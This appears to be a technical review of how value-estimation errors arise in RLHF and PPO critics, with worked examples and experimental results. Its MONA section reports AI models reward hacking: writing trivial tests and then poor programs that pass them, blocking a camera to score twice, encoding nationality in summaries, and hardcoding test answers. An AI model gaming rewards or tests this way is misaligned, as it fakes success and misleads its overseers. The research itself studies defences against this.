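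Some methods are closer to Q-learning because they learn values for partial responses. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), from 2022, learns token values from a fixed set of texts, using bootstrapped targets and a softened maximum. Errors in one token's value can again pass to the value of the token before it. The softened maximum covers only tokens that occur in the data, which limits how much an unfamiliar token can inflate the targets.

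Controlled Decoding (2023) steers a language model with a scorer for partial responses, which can be trained in two ways. One uses the final reward of a sampled completion, which is a Monte Carlo target. The other uses the scorer's own predictions for texts one token longer, averaged over the tokens the original model might write next. Errors can still spread between tokens because this second method bootstraps, but it takes no maximum, so its targets lack the consistent upward bias of Q-learning, as with the averaging learner in Omura and colleagues' experiment.

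Errors in values can also cause problems after training, when a model uses the values to choose each token. Rohatgi and colleagues return to the task of writing a text without the letter *c*. Correct values make *a* and *b* equally likely. If the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is *a*, the probability of writing *a* rises from 1/2 to (1+ε)/(2+ε) at every position.

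With ε = 0.1, a text of 100 letters contains on average 2.4 too many a's, about half the normal standard deviation of 5. A text of 10,000 letters contains 238 too many, which is almost five standard deviations. The same 10% error hardly affects short texts but puts long ones far outside the normal range. It changes which good responses the model writes, but none of them contains a c, so they all still earn the full reward.

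The growth disappears if the estimates agree with one another. Suppose V̂ contains the exact values for some reward, even a wrong one. The average of V̂ over the next token then equals V̂ for the current text, so the sampler chooses each token with probability

π₀(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) × V̂(x, y_1 … y_t) / V̂(x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Multiplying these probabilities over the whole response cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is π₀(y|x) × V̂(x,y)/V̂(x), where the only remaining value terms are the final score and the prompt's value.

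This is also the difference between value error and reward error. Values that are exactly right for a wrong reward model lead to the responses that model scores highly, and the error does not grow with the length of the response. Disagreements between the values at different tokens are value errors, and these can build up. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a network trained directly to predict values need not produce values that are consistent across tokens.

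The method lets the sampler go back and delete tokens, with a probability that depends on the values. If the final reward is exact and the value errors are bounded, the method can come as close as desired to the correct distribution, using computation that grows polynomially with length. In the letter task with trained value networks, it stayed closer to the correct distribution than ordinary token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew with length.

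### Repeated rounds of RLHF

In iterated RLHF, engineers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. The reward model never trains on its own scores, but mistakes can carry over between rounds if each round starts from the previous round's policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats.

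Later rounds were much more robust to overoptimisation. The gap between proxy and gold rewards shrank with each round, but the gains levelled off after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its initial version.

Starting each round from the latest policy was much less successful. The KL divergence built up from round to round, and the policy became less varied, which left less for later rounds to improve. The policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward was at or below zero in the third and fourth. A policy that restarted from the initial version each round, using the same kind of sampled preference data, improved every time.

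Gao and colleagues' formula for retraining may therefore be much too optimistic if the policy has already overoptimised before the reward model is replaced. However, Wolf and colleagues used small models, and recovery was easier with larger reward models in a variant that moved the policy partway back towards its earlier version.

### Agents that take many turns

An agent that browses the web or repairs software writes a response, receives a result from outside the model, and then writes another response. Zhang describes tasks that take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

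When a language model acts as an agent, the next state depends on the environment as well as on the old text and what the model wrote. A web page may have changed, or a program may fail for a reason the agent cannot see. If one score at the end is always within ε of the truth, the 2ε bound still holds, because every policy's average score is then within ε of its true average, however random the environment is. But outcomes vary more for reasons outside the agent's control, which makes a critic more attractive.

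Hidden information can also make it impossible to learn which actions deserve credit. Zhang gives a mathematical example that can be pictured as a machine with two buttons and a hidden switch. The agent always presses A when the switch is on and B when it is off, and it always succeeds. This would happen if A always works and B works only when the switch is off, but also if B always works and A works only when the switch is on. A is the better button in the first case and B in the second, but the logs are identical, so more data of the same kind would not help a critic that uses only the logs.

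### Planning towards a flawed reward

An agent may get poor results over many steps because its estimation errors accumulated, or because it estimated future rewards correctly and found a plan that exploits a mistake in the reward.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking when the plan needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a two-step programming task. The model first wrote test cases, which earned a reward if they were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. It then wrote a program, which earned a reward for passing those tests.

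Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the second step's reward. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate, thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues propose an alternative, called MONA, that trains each step only on its own reward, so writing easy tests brings no later benefit. In experiments with ten random seeds, the model trained this way with the same rewards received less measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. The setup was partly artificial, because they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

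A small grid world rules out value errors, which this experiment alone does not. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and earn 2 points. Each step deducts 0.01 points. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the values with tabular value iteration, which needs no neural network or noisy samples. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera. It correctly valued this plan more highly, as long as the detour took fewer than 100 extra steps.

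The value error in this case is essentially zero, and the problem is entirely in the reward. A more accurate critic would not fix it, and in a harder task might lead the agent to such a plan sooner. Better value estimates reduce compounded estimation errors, but preventing a plan like this one takes a better reward or a shorter horizon.

MONA shortens the horizon to a single step and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. The grid-world agent could still do the task when this judgement was quite noisy, although it needed a somewhat longer horizon. But the judgement must not be based on the actual outcome. In a loan application task, a model had to summarise each application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the summaries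 began to convey nationality through their tone. This outcome-based score was a Monte Carlo estimate, so the exploit returned without any bootstrapping.

MONA also cannot prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the listed answers.

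## What does PPO's value head compute, and how do its errors reach the policy?

A reward model scores a finished response, but PPO has to determine which of the response's tokens to make more likely. To do this, it uses the value head's predictions. Errors in those predictions can enter both the advantages that train the policy and the targets that train the value head. The setting λ controls how much bootstrapping is used in each.

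### One update, step by step

An update starts with the current policy writing fresh responses to a batch of prompts. Write s_t for the prompt plus the tokens before token y_t. Each token then receives a reward, which is its KL penalty:

r_t = −β ln[π(y_t|s_t)/π₀(y_t|s_t)]

Each token's reward includes a penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. The critic's value V(s_t) therefore estimates the final score minus the penalties still to come.

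The next quantity is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

With γ = 1 and no penalty, this residual is how much the prediction changed when the policy wrote y_t. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the final residual is the score minus the last prediction.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the residuals from each token onwards, with less weight on the later ones:

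Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, the advantage is the token's own residual. At λ = 1, every prediction after V(s_t) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these predictions cancel and the advantage is the rewards received minus V(s_t). For λ between 0 and 1, changes in the critic's predictions act like small extra rewards for individual tokens.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) writes the same formula as a weighted average of estimates. The first uses the next reward and then a prediction, the second uses the next two rewards and then a prediction, and so on. If L tokens remain, including y_t, the estimate that uses only received rewards has weight λ^(L−1).

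The policy then trains on the advantages through a clipped loss, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. Let ρ_t be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â_t)

where clip() limits the ratio to the given range and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and its advantage is positive, the loss rewards raising the probability to 0.12 but no further. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08.

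Clipping lets PPO make several passes over the same batch without changing the policy too much. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The average without clipping was negative because of one robot's very poor result.

The last step trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and a target, Â_t + V(s_t), where V(s_t) is the critic's prediction from before this update. At λ = 1, the target is the sum of the rewards received. At any lower λ, it also contains the critic's earlier predictions. PPO then discards the batch and samples new responses.

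### A three-token response

Suppose a three-token response gets a final score of 1, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 before the first, second and third tokens. There is no KL penalty, and γ = 1.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| TD residual | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
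| Advantage at λ = 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Critic's target at λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic's target at λ = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Critic's target at λ = 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |

The second token's advantage is −0.3 + 0.4λ, which changes sign at λ = 0.75. PPO therefore makes the token more likely at λ = 1 and less likely at λ = 0.5, although the response, the score and the predictions are the same.

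Which direction is right depends on how accurate the critic is. If 0.9 and 0.6 are the true expected scores, the second token lowered the expected score by 0.3 and a lucky third token made up for it, so λ = 0 gives exactly the right advantage. The λ = 1 estimate is +0.1 here because of noise, and would average −0.3 over many endings.

But suppose that every possible ending after the second token scores 1, so the prediction of 0.6 is 0.4 too low. The token's true advantage is then +0.1. Only λ = 1 gives this value, and at λ = 0.5 PPO makes a good token less likely. Sampling more endings would not help, because the critic's prediction would be wrong by the same amount each time.

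### How the critic's errors enter the advantage

A short calculation shows what happens in general. Let e_t be the value error in V(s_t), and keep γ = 1. Replacing each prediction by the true value plus its error changes the residual by

e_{t+1} − e_t

With true values, the first residual averages to the token's true advantage. The later residuals average to zero, because the policy's own tokens neither raise nor lower the expected reward on average. Everything else comes from the errors. The error e_{t+1} has weight +1 in the first residual and −λ in the second, which leaves 1 − λ. Continuing in the same way, the average error in Â_t is

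−e_t + (1−λ)(e_{t+1} + λe_{t+2} + λ²e_{t+3} + …)

where the sum stops at the prediction before the last token. In the example, the third prediction is 0.4 too low and λ is 0.5, so the second token's advantage is off by 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. That turns +0.1 into −0.1.

The first term, −e_t, depends only on the text before y_t, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The rest depends on y_t, because the critic's error varies with the text each token leads to. This part biases the gradient but vanishes at λ = 1. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves both results.

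The weights on the later errors add up to 1 − λ^(L−1), which is never more than 1, so the policy receives an average of the critic's errors rather than their sum. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, the biasing part is at most ε(1 − λ^(L−1)), which never exceeds ε, however long the response. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same bound. *SeeUPO* (2026) also counts the baseline term, so its bound is looser and works out to 2ε for γ = 1 and any λ below 1.

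The critic's input barely changes from one token to the next, so its errors are probably similar, and averaging similar errors removes little of the error. If the errors were independent, the average of many of them at λ = 0.95 would have a standard deviation only 0.16 times that of a single error.

Even a constant error in the critic can change the length of responses. A critic that is 0.5 too high at every point is harmless at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, a token that leads to 20 more tokens gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 0.32, while the token that ends the response gains nothing. Continuing therefore looks 0.32 better than stopping, even if both lead to the same score. A critic that is too low makes stopping look better.

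This matters at the start of training, because engineers often initialise the critic from the reward model. Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's outputs before the end marker were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they tried. If a critic starts with such outputs, its value estimates are usually much too low, which favours early stopping.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, saw responses get shorter soon after training began and traced this to the critic's initialisation. To remedy this, they train the critic on responses from a fixed policy before the policy starts to change.

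The −e_t term cancels exactly only in the average update on fresh responses, without clipping. After the first pass over a batch, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. Because the sign of the advantage determines which side of the clipping range applies, a baseline error that flips the sign can also switch a token's gradient on or off. Su and colleagues therefore bound these effects separately.

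Many implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation within the batch. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that this amplifies estimation noise late in training, when the true advantages are small.

### Why engineers accept the bias

A lower λ reduces noise. At λ = 1, a token's advantage includes the luck of every later token, and a lower λ replaces much of that luck with predictions. For a batch of B responses, Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of the gradient as

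(squared bias) + (variance per response)/B

Suppose an unbiased estimate has a variance of 100, and bootstrapping lowers the variance to 20 but adds a squared bias of 0.1. With 128 responses, the mean squared error is 0.78 without bootstrapping and 0.26 with it. With 4,096 responses, it is 0.02 without bootstrapping and 0.10 with it. Bootstrapping gives the smaller error below 800 responses and the larger error above that.

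Yuan and colleagues trace the usual setting of λ = 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout a task and their sum is noisy. They argue that there is less noise to remove when the only reward is a single score at the end, at least when training the critic.

### When the critic trains on its own predictions

The limit of ε is useful only if the critic's own errors stay small, and bootstrapped targets can make them grow. The critic's target is the advantage plus V(s_t), so −e_t cancels. The average error in the target is therefore the weighted average of the later errors:

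m_t = (1−λ)(e_{t+1} + λe_{t+2} + λ²e_{t+3} + …)

The following toy calculation shows how this accumulates. Suppose training always leaves the critic's prediction above its average target by the same small amount, b. Let e_L now be the critic's error with L tokens left, and m_L the error in its target. Before the last token, the target is just the score, so m₁ = 0 and e₁ = b. One token earlier in the response,

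m_{L+1} = (1−λ)e_L + λm_L

Since e_L = b + m_L, this simplifies to m_{L+1} = m_L + (1−λ)b. Each extra token adds (1−λ)b, so

e_L = b[1 + (1−λ)(L−1)]

| λ for the critic's targets | Critic's error with 500 tokens left | Weight of the final score in the target | Rounds needed to halve an initial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500b | 0 | 500 |
| 0.95 | about 26b | less than 1 in 100 billion | about 26 |
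| 0.99 | about 6b | 0.7% | about 6 |
| 1 | b | 100% | 1 |

The last column covers a different problem. The critic starts with the same error everywhere, then fits its targets perfectly in every round while the policy stays fixed. At λ = 0.95, information from the final score travels back about 20 tokens per round, so it takes around 25 rounds to reach the start of a 500-token response. In real training, the correct values would have changed by then.

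A constant b is a pessimistic assumption. If the fitting errors were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of b, the critic's error would have a standard deviation of about 1.5b at λ = 0.95 and about 22b at λ = 0. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) derive the general result for one-step targets: the estimate equals the true expected return minus the expected sum of the later residual errors.

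The training loss can stay low despite this growth, because it compares the critic with its targets rather than with the true values. If b is 0.02 and scores run from 0 to 1, the fit looks excellent, but at λ = 0.95 the first prediction is too high by 0.52. Qi and colleagues warn that a critic can easily fit a target made partly from its own predictions and still predict the received rewards poorly, so they recommend checking it against those rewards instead.

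They also force the critic's output to stay between the lowest and highest possible reward, which caps the growth. This is easy when a checker marks answers right or wrong. A reward model's score often has no fixed range, so engineers would have to impose one.

In the toy calculation, the errors again favour one length over another. At λ = 0.95, the accumulated error favours a token that leads to 500 more tokens over one that leads to 100 by 0.05 × 400 × b = 20b, or 0.4 when b is 0.02. If b were negative, the error would favour the shorter response by the same amount.

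### Separate and length-adaptive λ

Yuan and colleagues prevent the growth by using separate values of λ for the critic and the policy, which they call decoupled GAE. They train the critic with λ = 1, so its targets contain only rewards received and its error stays at b. They keep λ = 0.95 for the policy to reduce noise.

They argue that this adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever value function they use. That is true of the prediction they subtract as a baseline, but when the policy's λ is below 1, its advantages also contain later predictions, whose errors do bias the gradient. *Le Critique* also avoids this bias by setting both λs to 1, and recommends generally avoiding lower λs for language models.

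With a fixed λ, the final score has less weight in the first token's advantage when the response is longer. The reference summaries that Huang and colleagues used had at most 53 tokens. At that length, λ = 0.95 gives the final score about 7% of the weight. At 500 tokens the weight is practically zero, so the first token's advantage depends almost entirely on the critic.

*VAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response. The weights 1 + λ + λ² + … add up to 1/(1−λ), which is roughly the number of tokens over which GAE collects residuals. Setting this equal to αl, where α is a constant, gives

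λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

At the first token, the weight on the final score is then about e^(−1/α) for any long response.

| α | Used by | λ for 500 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Weight on the final score at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | 0.96 | 0.998 | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.99975 | 8% |
| 1.5 | Hou and colleagues | 0.9987 | 0.99993 | 51% |

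This weight can be constant and still be small. With α = 0.05, the first token's advantage still comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions, though the advantage now draws on a twentieth of the response instead of a fixed 20 tokens. All three methods train the critic with λ = 1. If one of them also used the length-adaptive λ for the critic's targets, the error in the toy example would reach at most about (1 + 1/α)b at any response length, which is 3.5b for α = 0.4.

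The last row comes from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose method helped train the open model GLM-5.2. The method updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic keeps up with the changing policy. It also adapts GAE to agents, whose transcripts include text from tools. The residual for the last token of one action uses the critic's prediction at the first token of the next action, skipping the tool's output because the policy did not write it.

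### How this differs from Q-learning

PPO's critic has no separate estimates for the possible next tokens, so it cannot use the largest one in its target as Q-learning does. Its target uses the prediction for the text the policy wrote, so over many responses the target averages over the policy's choices. If the critic's errors average to zero, the errors in its targets do too, as with the averaging learner in Omura and colleagues' experiment.

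The errors that do accumulate can therefore be positive or negative, unlike maximisation bias. In the toy calculation, a negative b produces an underestimate as large as the overestimate from a positive b of the same magnitude. A critic initialised from a reward model usually starts with value estimates that are too low.

PPO also keeps collecting new data that can correct its critic's overestimates, unlike the agent in the edge-of-reach experiments. But new scores correct the critic quickly only when the λ in its targets is very close to 1. At λ = 0.95, the score of a 500-token response has almost no direct effect on the critic's predictions at early tokens.

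PPO can still bootstrap at λ = 1 when a response hits a length limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues describe a version of PPO that cuts long tasks into segments and uses the critic's prediction to estimate the total reward after each cut, and an implementation can treat unfinished responses the same way.

### How the policy can still favour overrated text

PPO's policy update favors tokens with high estimated advantages, even though the critic's target takes no maximum. When λ is below 1, a token that leads to text the critic overrates gets too high an advantage, so PPO makes that token more likely. The policy then generates more overrated text, and the average value error over its responses rises.

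Fujimoto and colleagues proved a version of this for methods that adjust a robot's actions to increase a critic's estimate. They compared a small policy step that follows the critic with an equally small step that follows the true values:

estimate after the critic's step ≥ estimate after the true step ≥ true value after the true step ≥ true value after the critic's step

The first inequality holds because the critic's step raises the estimate most. The middle one assumes that, on average, the critic does not underestimate the value of the policy that the true step produces. The last holds because the true step raises the true value most. Together, they imply that the critic overestimates the value of the policy that its own step produces. Fujimoto and colleagues also found clear overestimation in experiments on two simulated robots.

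The proof does not cover PPO, whose critic only scores texts that the policy has sampled and does not indicate how to change a token. The increase in the overrated token's advantage also depends on how long the error lasts. Suppose λ is 0.95 and a confident opening makes the critic's prediction 1 too high. The advantage of the token that caused the error rises by only 0.05 if the error disappears one token later, but by 0.99 if it lasts for the next 100 tokens.

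Clipping slows this process, but not by much over many updates. If each batch raised a token's probability by a factor of 1.2, it would go from 1% to about 95% in 25 batches. In the toy calculation with λ = 0.95, the critic takes about as long to correct half of an initial error at the start of a 500-token response. If the critic uses λ = 1, the next batch of scores pulls the overrated predictions towards the true values. If the policy also uses λ = 1, the overrated token gains nothing on average. The KL penalty also pulls the policy back, whether or not the critic is right.

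Su and colleagues analyse this feedback between policy and critic and derive a bound on the combined error. The bound includes a factor of 1/(1−c), where c measures how strongly the policy and critic affect each other. c grows with the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the critic's, and it is zero when the policy's λ is 1. This supports letting the critic learn faster than the policy, as Hou and colleagues do. The result assumes Monte Carlo targets and a critic that can represent the true values. It guarantees that the error stays bounded when c is below 1, but it does not show that training becomes unstable when c is above 1.

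## What have experiments found about the value head's errors?

In most recent experiments on PPO's critic, language models solve mathematics or programming problems and a program checks their answers. This leaves almost no reward error, so any training failure must come from the critic or some other part of the algorithm. These studies therefore measure value error but provide little evidence about reward error. Yuan and colleagues removed the KL penalty because a policy cannot exploit a rule-based answer checker the way it can exploit a reward model.

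### An early test with a learned reward

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, against a learned reward fitted to comparisons of chat replies. They set λ to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell with each reduction. Lowering λ increases bootstrapping, so more bootstrapping made PPO worse at raising the score it was optimising. This points to value error, because a mistake in the reward model would not by itself lower the reward model's own score.

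They also compared PPO with simpler methods on chat and on summaries of Reddit posts. Vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic as a baseline but uses λ = 1 and no clipping. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action, as RLOO does, but subtracts a running average of past rewards instead of an average for the same prompt. GPT-4 then judged how often each method's responses beat a reference response, in per cent:

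| Method | Use of the critic | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline and bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | None | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | None | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | None | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Going from PPO to vanilla policy gradient removes both bootstrapping and clipping. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it barely changed the reward, so bootstrapping probably explains most of the difference in win rate, which was 20 points for Llama. Replacing the critic with a running average then raised the win rate by at most 3 points. The trained critic was therefore no more useful as a baseline than the running average, though the comparison isn't exact because REINFORCE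 also gives every token the same credit.

In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, Llama's chat replies averaged 16.5 tokens after training with PPO, compared with 39.1 with vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 with RLOO using four responses per prompt. A critic that undervalued unfinished replies could explain PPO's shorter replies if λ was below 1, but the researchers did not check the critic's predictions.

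GPT-4 was not the reward model, so its judgements can serve as a rough gold reward. The methods that earned more proxy reward generally won more often by those judgements. But the study left overoptimisation to future work, so it doesn't show whether bootstrapping makes a policy exploit a reward model more or less.

### How accurate are the critic's predictions?

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, compared a critic's predictions with nearly exact values. They trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems with checkable answers. To estimate the true value of a partly written solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and took the share of correct answers, which has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

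A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of this value. For the larger model on competition problems, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to only about 65%. It often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising and promising ones as hopeless.

The critic did even worse at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic's accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing.

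Bootstrapping did not cause these errors, because Kazemnejad and colleagues trained the critic on the rewards received (λ = 1, chosen after trying values between 0.95 and 1). The errors grew towards the end of a solution, even though less of it remained to predict. The team suspects that the critic had memorised the openings of solutions, which resemble the training data, and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

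Explained variance, a standard check on a critic, did not reveal the critic's errors. It is the share of the variation in the critic's targets that its predictions account for, and here it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which usually indicates a well-trained critic. A critic can score that well and still be useless for comparing steps. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the critic predicts 0.95 or 0.05 for each problem regardless of the steps taken so far. The returns have a variance of 0.25, and subtracting the predictions leaves 0.0475, so the explained variance is 0.81 even though the critic gives every possible next step in a problem the same value.

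The ranking test also has a weakness, because most steps hardly change the chance of success and sampling noise may decide which of five similar steps appears best. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated values by averaging nine sampled continuations, they identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training, so there were real differences that the critic could have found.

*TPPO* (2026) reports similar results for newer models. It measures only whether the critic gets the direction right when the chance of success rises or falls between two points in a response. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint, about what chance would give, and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the model wrongly stated that an equation had only one solution, and the chance of success dropped by 0.992 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

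### Starting the critic from a reward model

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Response length collapsed during training, and accuracy fell with it. They traced the collapse in length to the critic's initialisation.

The answer checker had no reason to prefer short responses, so the researchers looked at the critic. A reward model tends to give unfinished responses lower scores the more incomplete they are. When used as a critic, it therefore predicts low values early in a response and higher values later, even if the chance of success hasn't changed.

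Each rise in the predictions counts as credit for the token before it. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95, a token early in a long response gets an advantage of about 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = +0.2, whether or not the final answer is correct. Tokens near the end get less of this unearned credit because fewer rises follow them. Yuan and colleagues measured this pattern in the advantages and concluded that it pushed the model towards text that normally appears early, and so towards shorter responses.

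Pretraining the critic prevented the collapse, and the amount of pretraining seemed to matter. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model whose critic had 50 steps of pretraining answered 20.6% of the AIME questions correctly, compared with 30.1% for 100 steps of pretraining and 25.1% for 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop between 100 and 150 steps to overfitting, but the test used only two years of AIME questions, so the drop could also be noise.

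The full method used a pretrained critic, trained it on Monte Carlo targets, and set λ below 1 for the policy. It scored 41.9% on AIME, while ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and GRPO scored 35.8%. In a separate comparison that allowed longer responses, it scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

It is harder to say how much each change contributed. A run listed as lacking separate λs for the critic and the policy scored 29.4%, which looks like the cost of letting the critic train on its own predictions at λ = 0.95. But its results match those of a run from another experiment, in which both λs were 1, on three of four measures:

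| Run | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of 32 attempts | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| "Without" separate λs | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Policy λ = 1, critic λ = 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |
| Policy λ = 0.99, critic λ = 1 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Policy λ = 0.95, critic λ = 1 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |

The second and third rows probably describe the same run, because three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence and a run with both λs at 1 also lacks separate λs. Similarly, the full method's scores are closest to those of the run with a policy λ of 0.99.

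If so, the drop from 41.9% to 29.4% came from raising the policy's λ from 0.99 to 1, which makes its advantages noisier. The drop would then be evidence for using some bootstrapping in the policy's advantages, but would not test bootstrapped targets for the critic. The jump from 5.6% to 41.9% is still strong evidence that value errors had severely impaired ordinary PPO, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the pretraining and how much from the new targets.

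### Predictions outside the possible range

Qi and colleagues tested the critic's targets more directly. They trained a small reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy on them, so a failure would suggest a fault in the algorithm rather than in the model or the reward.

The critic's errors do not cause every collapse of PPO. Ordinary PPO failed even at λ = 1, where those errors do not bias the advantages. Qi and colleagues attributed the failure to PPO's clipping, which lets a common token's probability rise from 0.8 to 0.96 in one update but a rare token's only from 0.001 to 0.0012. When they limited the absolute change in probability instead, training became stable.

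Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so every true value was between 0 and 1, but the critic's predictions went well outside that range. Forcing its output to stay between 0 and 1 allowed the training reward to approach 100%.

Qi and colleagues first trained the critic on targets that contained its own predictions. Explained variance measured against those targets was misleading, because it quickly rose to almost 1 while training remained unstable. When they switched to Monte Carlo targets, learning became faster and more stable, and explained variance settled at a more believable level.

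Larger experiments supported limiting the critic's output. On about 40,300 problems, removing the limit slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. Qi and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter models using a critic with Monte Carlo targets and a length-adaptive λ but no output limit, and they rescaled the advantages in each batch. One of the models stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps, but it continued to improve with the limit and without the rescaling. Monte Carlo targets alone are therefore not always enough to make a critic safe to use.

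### How much does a better critic help?

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic's estimates with the average of nine continuations sampled from each step. These averages were within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time. Each update took up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one, but both models needed far fewer updates. The small model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, and the large one in two-thirds.

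PPO used λ = 1 in that comparison, so its critic was only a baseline, and the critic's errors did harm by leaving noise in the updates. The sampled values were accurate enough for Kazemnejad and colleagues to credit each step with the change in value it caused, which also removes the random variation from later steps. Part of the improvement therefore came from calculating advantages differently.

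*Le Critique* made the critic more accurate by giving it information the policy never saw, such as the correct answer. Both λs were 1, so a better critic could help only by reducing noise. The improvement was largest on Sudoku puzzles, which the model solved one cell per turn. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to judge a half-filled grid, and it did worse than GRPO's group average. A critic that could see the completed grid did better than both.

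The timing of a critic's errors may matter as much as their size. *Le Critique* also tested a baseline that mixes the group average with the critic's prediction in whatever proportions best predict rewards. The mixture began with the group average alone and shifted towards the critic during training. It shifted furthest on Sudoku, where the critic had done worst on its own. A likely explanation is that the critic became useful later, but its early errors had already slowed the policy's learning.

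Other results suggest that a higher explained variance often does little to improve the policy. Wei and colleagues compared a critic that was given the reference solution with one that was not. At the last token of a response, the first explained 97% of the variance and the second 53%, yet the two policies' validation accuracy never differed by more than 0.9 points. The critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response. A critic that can identify a correct answer only after the model has written it does little to show which steps led to it.

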